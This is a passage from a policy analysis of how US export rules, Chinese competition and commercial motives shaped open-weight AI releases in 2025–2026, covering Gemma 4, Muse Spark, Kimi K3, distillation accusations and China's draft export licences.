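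These losses were noticeable but not crippling, and they overlapped. From 26 June to 1 July the public could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6, so neither company could use its newest model to take customers from the other. The two waits also differed in a way the table doesn't show. OpenAI's customers waited for a product they had never used, while some of Anthropic's had begun to use Fable 5 and lost it without warning.

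Foreign partners in Project Glasswing, who use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, fared worst. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government to restore their access. The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but by October it was still unclear whether the August framework allowed companies to share unreleased models with foreign governments.

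### Reactions abroad

Several foreign developers used the Anthropic order in their marketing. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model that any company anywhere could run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a leading Japanese laboratory, advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, also advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

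Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three foreign releases responses to the order. The order may have prompted the sales pitches, but it could not have prompted the development of the models, since nobody trains a competitive model in a day or two. Z.ai and Rio could at most have moved up launches that were already close. Palantir sells software that helps organisations run AI on their own systems, so its advice suits its business.

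Graylin and Rosenwasser cite usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the traffic among its top models in 2026. The two figures have different bases, but the increase is still huge. Nearly all of it must have happened before the order, because the article appeared less than three weeks afterwards. OpenRouter also counts the amount of text processed rather than the money spent, which gives cheap models more weight. Developers who use OpenRouter can switch models easily, unlike a bank that has built a product around one supplier.

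Governments had begun building on Chinese models before the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think, both built on Qwen. K2 Think came out in September 2025, nine months before Anthropic lost access to its own models. Price, quality and the freedom to modify the weights were already good reasons to choose Qwen. The order gave governments another reason, because the US government had now shown that it could cut off an American service overnight.

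Once downloaded, an American open-weight model would protect a foreign customer from that risk just as well as a Chinese one. Chinese labs benefit because, as Chan observed, many of the best open models are theirs. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 also had closed American substitutes, including Anthropic's older models and GPT-5.5. Many probably switched to one of those without having to consider a non-American supplier.

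The 19 days without Fable 5 would be a good test of whether the order made customers switch, because the period had a clear beginning and end. If daily records showed Anthropic's foreign customers moving to Chinese models after 12 June and returning after 1 July, the order would be the likely cause. If they moved and stayed, the evidence for that would be weaker, because GLM-5.2 came out the day after the order and Kimi K3 on 16 July. Graylin and Rosenwasser offer no such records, so their claim that the order caused a lasting loss of trust rests on what suppliers advertised and on a trend that was already well under way.

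## Release decisions of US open-weight publishers

Foreign customers who want a model nobody can switch off would have less reason to choose a Chinese one if American companies published equally good weights. US rules allowed this, because the 2025 export rule exempted published weights and the August 2026 framework covered only closed models. Between August 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and Thinking Machines published weights, but OpenAI, Google and Meta kept their best models closed.

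### OpenAI and the attacker's version of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes them as text-only reasoning models under the Apache licence. They were not OpenAI's most capable models, and it released the closed GPT-5 two days later.

Chinese competition was part of OpenAI's reason for publishing an open model. Fortune (2025) reports that after the success of DeepSeek's open models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Two months later he announced that an open model was coming.

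OpenAI had planned to release its open-weight model in mid-July. *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Altman postponed the release shortly before then for more safety tests, and that the researcher Aidan Clark explained, "This one can't be deprecated." The voluntary delay lasted about three weeks, not much shorter than the 30 days a US review can now take.

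In the most unusual tests, OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker by retraining gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. They also trained it for hacking on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Even then, the model did not reach "High", the level at which OpenAI's safety policy requires extra safeguards. It also did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI was already selling.

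OpenAI then compared the retrained model with other developers' open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing model came close to it without special training. Chinese releases therefore helped OpenAI by making gpt-oss a smaller addition to the existing risk. The tests are a less reliable guide to risk in later years, because someone may invent a better way of retraining that would work on the copies of gpt-oss people already have.

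### Google's new licence for Gemma

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 (Seroter, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*). The family has four models. The largest, with 31 billion parameters, ranked third among open models on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, according to Techzine's *Google launches Gemma 4 with a broad licensing model*. The smallest run on phones. All four draw on the same research as Gemini 3, Google's closed flagship at the time, so Google was again giving away smaller models related to a product it sells.

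Gemma 4 was the first of Google's Gemma models released under the Apache licence, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*. Earlier versions came with Google's own, more restrictive terms. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement attributes the change to developers' feedback. In Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) post, its open-source team also called open technology "good for our company".

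An unsigned essay, *The License Has a Chinese Co-Author*, argues that Chinese laboratories forced Google to replace its licence terms. Corporate lawyers disliked the old terms, which reserved a right to restrict use of the models "remotely or otherwise". Meanwhile, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were publishing strong models under standard licences, so a customer could avoid the legal review by choosing one of those models.

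This is plausible and also fits Google's explanation, since developers who ask for a better licence have usually seen one elsewhere. But the essay's only evidence for the motive is timing, and one of the models on its list came out five days after Gemma 4. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* provides better evidence that Google had reason to worry. It cites a count of new adaptations of open models in which the share based on Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% by February 2026.

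### Meta's two kinds of model

Meta's change of policy was the most abrupt. It had published its Llama models since February 2023, but on 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). The model was close to the frontier on some tasks. *Life After Llama* reports that in Meta's own tests it scored 42.8% on a hard set of health questions, against 40.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

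Meta gave a safety reason for not open-sourcing Muse Spark. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as saying that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". The model's chemical and biological abilities crossed Meta's "high risk" threshold before the company added safeguards.

Even if safety was a reason, Meta may also have had a commercial motive, because it was trying to catch up with companies that sell access to their models. It had not given up on open models, though. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that on the day Muse Spark launched, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised new open models.

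The first release, Muse Glimmer, came on 10 August. Meta distilled the 30-billion-parameter model from Muse Spark and gave it an Apache licence. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta promised on the same day to publish Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that American open models should be the best in the world and that a few companies should not control powerful AI.

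On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder, a closed model. Three days later it published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies this as the model promised in August. Constantin's *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026) reports Wang's statement that Meta would "generally not open-source our most powerful models" because of "both safety and capabilities". By "capabilities" he could have meant that the best models are dangerous or that they are commercially valuable. Five weeks earlier Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them.

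In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter on open models, ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. Lambert places Muse Spark Open somewhat above GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Muse Spark Open was still the strongest American open model by a wide margin.

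Two things had changed since Wang called the first Muse Spark unsuitable. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the open version had extra safety training and met the company's thresholds for release. Chinese laboratories had also published stronger models. The extra training is the weaker justification for release, because anyone with the weights can try to remove its effects with further training. Meta itself recommends that users add their own guardrails.

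Constantin suggests that the EU AI Act's open-source exemption rewards Meta's split between open and closed models. Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify, because under its licence companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement, and the Commission rejects similar conditions based on a company's number of users. Glimmer's Apache licence has no such condition, so the exemption could have been a small reason for publishing Glimmer.

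Meta's choices matter to governments that build national models on published weights. Chavez and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, found that of the 36 base models such projects had disclosed by January 2026, 14 were Llama and 5 were Qwen. If Meta's closed models lead some of these governments to choose Qwen next time, the switch will look like displacement even though no licensing rule caused it.

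### Nvidia and the newer publishers

Nvidia introduced its Nemotron 3 family in December 2025. It published the smallest model, with about 30 billion parameters, immediately and planned versions of roughly 100 billion and 500 billion for 2026. Nvidia's own licence for the models allows commercial use. Chief executive Jensen Huang said an open platform would give developers the transparency and efficiency they need to build AI agents. Nemotron was well behind the best open models by October, when Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open models ahead of the best Western ones, excluding that week's releases.

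Thinking Machines published Inkling on 15 July 2026 under the Apache licence. The model has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active at a time, and Raschka puts it in the same size class as GLM-5.2. The company described Inkling as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" (quoted by Willison), but presented it as a good base for customers to adapt, preferably through Tinker, its paid retraining service.

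The company also announced a smaller version, Inkling-Small, but held back the weights until it had finished testing, according to Axios. It has since published them, as Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* confirms. The delay, like OpenAI's in 2025, was for the developer's own tests.

Thinking Machines used outputs of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of Inkling's training. Sequoia Capital, a venture investor, notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid the same use of their models. American publishers therefore face restrictions unrelated to release licensing. Zuckerberg also complains about such restrictions in his essay, naming limits on training data and on distillation, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*.

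### Who can afford to give a model away

A company that sells access to a model loses sales when it publishes the weights, but one that sells chips or cloud computing may gain from publishing, since people need computers to run what they download.

Suppose a closed model would earn $100 million in profit from selling access, and publishing its weights would cut that profit to $20 million but lead developers to spend an extra $300 million on computing. A company that sells only access would be $80 million worse off. A chip maker that keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar would gain $150 million and come out $70 million ahead. It would break even if it kept about 27 cents.

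Nvidia closely fits the chip maker's case. It can also benefit when a rival publishes a model, and it offered Inkling on its own service from the day of release (NVIDIA, 2026). Google earns money from both access and computing, which may be why it publishes Gemma and sells Gemini. Meta relies on advertising and can do without most of the access revenue, although the revenue condition in its new licence lets it charge the larger companies that use Muse Spark Open.

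Start-ups have less income to rely on. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists hosting, adapting models for customers and building agents as their sources of income. OpenAI, by contrast, depends on selling access to its models, but gpt-oss was weaker than its paid models, so OpenAI lost few sales by publishing it.

These differences also affect which publishers a licence requirement would deter. If a review cost $10 million, the chip maker in the example would still gain $60 million by publishing. A start-up that expected to gain $5 million from publishing would keep the weights private or never train the model.

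### Comparing the dates

The table lists each release decision beside a government action from around the same time. Regulation can't have caused a decision made before it, unless the company expected the regulation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) is the source for the May 2026 testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

| Company decision | Date | Government action |
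|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | White House plan encouraging open models, 13 days earlier |
| Google adopts the Apache licence for Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | Testing agreement with Google, 33 days later |
| Meta launches Muse Spark closed | 8 April 2026 | Executive order, 55 days later |
| Thinking Machines publishes Inkling | 15 July 2026 | Executive order, 43 days earlier |
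| Meta publishes Glimmer and promises Muse Spark 1.2 | 10 August 2026 | Briefing on the framework, 6 days earlier |
| Meta publishes Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Reported plan to review open models, 63 days earlier |

US review does little to explain the decisions up to April 2026. Meta had not joined the voluntary testing when it chose not to release Muse Spark's weights. The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta was still outside the arrangement on 24 June but expected to sign soon.

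Meta's later decisions are more consistent with an effect of regulation. Within a week of learning that the framework left out open models, Meta promised to open its most advanced model. The White House then reportedly prepared to include open models, and by October Meta was keeping its best model closed. But Zuckerberg had promised open models in April and argued for them in the Wall Street Journal in July, before the briefing. Closing Muse Wonder was also a poor way to avoid review, since the August terms applied to closed models.

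American companies published more because of Chinese competition, which is probably also why Google loosened its terms. Revenue and safety both explain why the companies kept their best models closed, while competition does not. These two motives are hard to separate because a company's most capable model is usually both its most valuable and its most dangerous. The clearest evidence that safety mattered is that OpenAI postponed the release of a model it already planned to give away.

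Little evidence suggests that fear of liability drove these choices. Google gave up its contractual right to restrict how people used Gemma, an odd step for a company worried about being blamed for misuse. But Meta kept an acceptable-use policy for Muse Spark Open, which might help it in court. Companies seldom announce such worries, so their silence is only weak evidence that they had none.

### What a secret framework hides

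None of the company statements or press accounts of these releases attributes a delay, a change or a cancellation to government review. Meta's delay in releasing the Muse Spark weights is the most suspicious. On 11 August, eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that the weights would come "in the coming weeks", but they came more than nine weeks after the promise. Meta's release post gives no reason for the wait and doesn't mention a government review. The extra safety training and the work of making the model run on Apple computers could account for the time, but so could talks with officials.

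Such talks would leave few traces. If a company planned ten open releases and dropped two after talking privately with an official, outsiders would see only the eight releases, just as they would if the company had planned eight from the start.

Keeping the threshold secret removes another way to check whether companies are holding models just below it. Researchers can look for models that stop just short of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations because that number is public. Nobody outside the US process can do the same when the threshold is a classified score on a hacking test. A company that weakened a model to stay below that score could present it as its second-best model, which is how Meta presented Muse Spark Open, for its own stated reasons.

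Exempt publishers may lose customers even if no release is delayed. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model for review. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models with the government's approval.

The framework documents that Protect Democracy sued to obtain could show whether officials ever meant to review open models and where the threshold lies, but not which releases companies gave up before they spoke to an official.

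## Kimi K3 and proposals to restrict Chinese open models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed officials in Washington far more than any American open release had. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In the 11 days between those dates, US officials accused Moonshot of copying American models and revived old plans to restrict Chinese ones, while much of the US technology industry asked them not to restrict open weights.

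### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Inkling, which Thinking Machines had published the day before K3's launch. According to Moonshot's technical blog, quoted by SemiAnalysis, the network is divided into 896 "experts", and the model uses about 16 at a time. This saves computation but not memory, since the model may need any of the experts next. Even at four bits per parameter, a common form of compression, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. Hardly anyone can run a model that large at home, so although anyone may download K3, most people will use it through Moonshot or another company that hosts it.

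K3 is expensive by Chinese standards. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output, while DeepSeek charges $1.74 and $3.48 for its V4 Pro. The Decoder puts K3's cost per task at about $0.94, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's and half that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

Moonshot also kept some control over the published model. According to TechInformed, companies that sell access to K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot, but companies that use it only internally do not. The newsletter Roo puts the threshold for that agreement at $20 million in annual revenue.

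### How far open models trail closed ones

In Moonshot's own tests, K3 scored below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but above Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on most coding and agent tasks. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on launch day that early benchmarks might overstate the model's reliability in real work. The warning was reasonable, because DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 Pro level with American models about two months older, while CAISI, using tests it chose in advance, some of them unpublished, found V4 Pro about eight months behind.

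The best independent evidence on K3 concerns hacking. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested K3 and published their results four days before its weights came out. They gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web code, and asked it to turn them into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

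The testers also tried K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

The American models ran with their safeguards switched off, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results therefore compare what the models can do, rather than what the public can get from them. A criminal who uses a closed model has to get past its safeguards, so K3 is at less of a disadvantage in practice than in these tests.

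Models behind the frontier can also do damage. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack six releases of Firefox. They started from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and each working attack cost about $1,000.

CAISI and AISI did not express K3's deficit in months. The table gives such estimates for other open models.

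| What the testers measured | Open model | Lag behind closed models | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability index | Best open models, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Average of five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months | AISI |
| Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
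| Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | Best open models, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

GLM-5.2 was relatively strong at hacking. CAISI (2026) found that its overall performance matched that of a closed model from December 2025, while its hacking matched that of one from February 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro was relatively weak at hacking. It solved 32% of a set of hacking challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5, but 97% of a set of competition maths problems, against 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. V4 Pro is therefore a good substitute for GPT-5.5 for solving maths problems but a poor one for converting old software.

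It's hard to find a steady trend in the lag. AISI estimated that the lag in hacking had shrunk by mid-2026. But the open models had only matched closed ones from February or earlier, and AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether they would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI's October estimate of 6–7 months suggests that they had not yet done so, though it is based on different tests. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag was about three months in October 2025 and four the following May. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

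### Adoption before and after June 2026

Many customers accept an older level of capability because it costs less. At the developers' advertised prices, hacking tasks that both models always solved cost AISI $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Four days after the June order against Anthropic, Gordon (2026) suggested in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the order might give Chinese open models a big boost. By then, most of the growth in their use had already happened. In the count of new fine-tuned models that Sequoia Capital cited, the share built on Alibaba's Qwen had risen from 1% to 69% by February 2026, so it could rise by at most another 31 percentage points, less than half of the earlier gain. Most of the rise in Chinese models' share of OpenRouter traffic also came before the order.

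The Qwen figures are weak evidence about models of K3's size. Alibaba publishes Qwen in small versions that one person can retrain on a single machine, and developers may upload many variants that nobody uses. The count would also leave out a company that pays for K3 through a hosting service.

Demand for K3 came after the June restrictions had ended. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. By then the public could use both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so a lack of access to the American models does not explain the new subscriptions. Some subscribers may have come to distrust American suppliers after the order, but subscription numbers don't distinguish that motive from curiosity about a strong new model. The order also did not lead to K3's development,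 since Moonshot launched the model only 34 days after it.

### The distillation dispute

US officials attribute part of Moonshot's progress to distillation. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, wrote that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, according to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. The Next Web reported that the White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to build K3, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

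The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3's launch, three in June and 15 in July. That may be enough time to collect outputs for a last round of training, but not enough for Fable's outputs to account for the whole model. Moonshot would have had much longer to use earlier Claude models. TechRadar reports that Anthropic had already accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distillation in February.

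China's Commerce Ministry denied the July accusation and added that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as the Chinese government's first direct response to the charge against Moonshot in its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and dated the activity back to late 2024, according to Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The ministry called the charges groundless and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times.

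The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard. The accusation has some merit, because Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on outputs of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals to train on their models' outputs. The American complaint is about covert use that violates the owner's terms, so the fact that distillation is common doesn't refute it.

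The September advisory may help American laboratories recognise and close the accounts involved, which could slow the next Chinese model. It can't change K3, because the published weights already contain whatever the model learned.

Distillation also changes how much of its lead a developer loses to a release review. A rival that learns from a model's outputs can't begin until it has access to the model, so a 30-day review delays the rival too. A laboratory with a 120-day lead would lose a quarter of it to the review if its rivals worked independently, but none if they relied entirely on distilling its model. Moonshot presumably combines distillation with independent work.

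### What a ban on Chinese models could reach

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that parts of the administration had already tried in 2025 to introduce something close to a ban on foreign open models. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive US technology. TechRadar reports that DeepSeek was nearly listed for allegedly helping China's military and intelligence services, but that the White House held back to avoid raising tensions. After K3's launch, Lawfare wrote that new listings of Chinese technology companies seemed certain.

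Adding a laboratory to the Entity List probably would not cut off American access to its published weights, although Axios described a listing as effectively cutting off access to the laboratory's models. The list restricts what people send to a company, and downloading a file from a public website sends the company nothing. Customers of Moonshot's own service would be at greater legal risk, since their prompts might contain controlled technology.

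Z.ai's experience supports this reading. The Commerce Department added the company, then called Zhipu, to the Entity List in January 2025, and it has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Together, an American hosting company, has served GLM-4.7, which Z.ai published in December 2025, and Epoch AI's data include results from that service.

Sanctions of the kind Bessent mentioned could reach further, because they usually forbid Americans to do business with the target. They could stop large American hosting companies from signing the agreement that Moonshot's licence requires, but a bank running K3 on its own machines needs no agreement. The hosting companies wouldn't need one either if Moonshot had used the Apache licence, so by keeping some commercial control over K3, Moonshot also gave the US government more leverage over the model.

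Axios reports that in 2025 officials also considered an executive order that would allow American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such an order could greatly reduce the American supply of K3, because few customers can run it themselves. It would have much less effect on small Qwen models that companies run on their own computers, and none on hosting services abroad.

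The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office also considered an official warning about Chinese laboratories. A warning would probably influence defence contractors and banks most, since they answer to the government or to cautious regulators. Everyone else could still download the models, and criminals would ignore the warning. Tom's Hardware concluded that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

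Governments had their best chance to restrict K3 in the 11 days before Moonshot published the weights. CAISI had already tested the model but had no authority to stop a Chinese company from releasing it. Beijing had that power and was reportedly considering export restrictions on AI models. The White House seemed to want to take a hard line on China without harming open development in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

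### The November rule on remote computing

The US government has more influence over models that Chinese laboratories have not trained yet, because those laboratories want American chips. Earlier export controls covered shipments of chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said its new rule would stop companies from getting around the controls this way.

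Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the terms, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the rule applies above roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work as one are counted together, so operators can't avoid the rule by dividing chips among them.

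Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes many American-owned operations there. In the same document, the bureau formally deleted 4E091, the January 2025 entry that controlled the weights of closed models.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each of its models starts out four months behind a steadily advancing frontier, its newest model would be seven months behind on average with a release every six months, and ten months behind with a release every 12. The lag of Chinese models as a group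 would grow less if other laboratories released models between Moonshot's, but the rule may slow those laboratories too.

The November rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a German company can still rent American chips to run its copy of K3. This gives a Chinese laboratory short of chips another reason to publish its weights. Krywko points out that publication could spread K3 well beyond the machines Moonshot controls, which matters because Moonshot ran out of capacity in three days. The rule may reduce the number of Chinese models but make Chinese laboratories more inclined to publish them.

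### The open letter and its critics

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many other organisations defended open weights in a letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 77 signatories that day, according to PPC Land, and has since grown to more than 250. The letter doesn't mention China or K3. Most of it would be compatible with a restriction on Chinese models alone, though the signatories were responding to reports of such a restriction.

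They warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Restrictions might put the United States further behind, but the strongest open-weight models were already Chinese even though the country had not restricted open weights.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was blunter than the letter, saying that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. But an excellent model can still be dangerous, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in the government tests. Huang also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

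Microsoft and the other signatories argue that open weights let customers keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on one supplier. They are right, but American open weights offer the same freedom, so the argument supports having good open models, not Chinese ones in particular. A customer who had to give up K3 in July could have kept that freedom only by using a weaker model, since even Meta's Muse Spark Open, published three months later, ranked behind K3.

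Smaller firms also signed the letter, including the hosting companies Together and Fireworks and the start-up investor Y Combinator. They have a clear interest in open models, because a start-up can build on one without training its own or paying a frontier laboratory for every task. The best counterargument is that start-ups would depend on a supply they don't control, since Moonshot could stop publishing models or the Chinese government could make it stop. A start-up would keep its copy of K3, but that copy would fall further behind newer models every month.

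On security, the signatories say defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. Closed models are better at hacking than open ones, so a defender with access to a closed model already has the stronger tool, but can lose that access. Anthropic's foreign partners lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of a US order, whereas they could have kept using a model they had downloaded.

Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. In Anthropic's 27 July statement, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither of his main fears. An authoritarian government could still secretly train a powerful model for its army, and criminals who want to attack networks or make biological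 weapons are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

Amodei instead wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubts that wide access favours defenders. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

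The Next Web observes that Anthropic is the company whose business was directly harmed in this dispute, since Moonshot allegedly distilled its models. Chip controls and action against distillation would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. It counts in Amodei's favour that he rejected the measure that would have most directly protected Anthropic's American sales.

Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests is a form of release licensing if failing a test blocks a release. The tests will be much harder to pass for open models because users can remove the safeguards, so the rule could amount to a ban on the strongest open models even though nobody called for one. Amodei answers that testers should find out whether the risk is manageable instead of assuming the result, and he points to research on training methods that might make open weights safer.

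He also concedes that effective testing would have to include China. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests a partial solution, which is to let a model onto the American market only if it passes the tests. That would give the US government some influence over Alibaba, which has services to sell, and over companies that host K3. A laboratory that only wants people to download its weights could skip the tests, while its American competitors would have to wait for their results.

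### Whether free weights weaken the incentive to build frontier models

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objects to open weights on economic grounds. In a post quoted by Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, he called them "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI progress. A closed laboratory recovers the cost of training by selling access, and it cannot charge nearly as much once customers can get a similar model without paying its developer.

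Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and stays on the market for 12 months. It earns $400 million a month in profit until an open substitute appears and $50 million a month afterwards. If the substitute takes seven months to appear, the laboratory earns $3.05 billion and can pay for a bigger model next time. If it takes four months, the laboratory earns $2 billion and breaks even. In the four-month case, a 30-day review that delays the launch but not the substitute or the model's replacement cuts earnings to $1.6 billion, so the laboratory loses $400 million. Release licensing and open competition each shorten the period of high profits, so a review that a laboratory could easily afford without competition may cause a loss when a free substitute appears soon after launch.

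K3's price suggests that the drop in profits may be less steep than this. Even when a model's weights are free, somebody has to pay for the chips that run it. At Moonshot's prices, a task on K3 cost about as much as one on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was the better model in Moonshot's own tests. Customers had little financial reason to leave OpenAI for Moonshot's service, though competition among hosting companies could bring K3's price down.

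OpenAI signed the letter in favour of open weights a few days after Ball's post, so it can't have regarded them as a threat to its survival. Lambert, whose newsletter also signed, thinks that many people who shape the American debate have an incentive to play down how good the best open models are.

If free models did deprive the leading laboratories of money, open developers would suffer too. Those that distil closed models rely on others to pay for new ones, and they would have less to copy if frontier progress slowed. Some people would welcome the slowdown that Ball warns about, because they think AI is advancing too fast to be safe.

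## China's draft export licences for AI models

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories, so the Chinese government can restrict their supply as the US government cannot. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the country's largest and best models. Under the draft, a laboratory would need a licence to publish such a model's weights, but officials would grant it automatically. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through online services.

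### Filing rules inside China

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, already regulate services offered to the public in China. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

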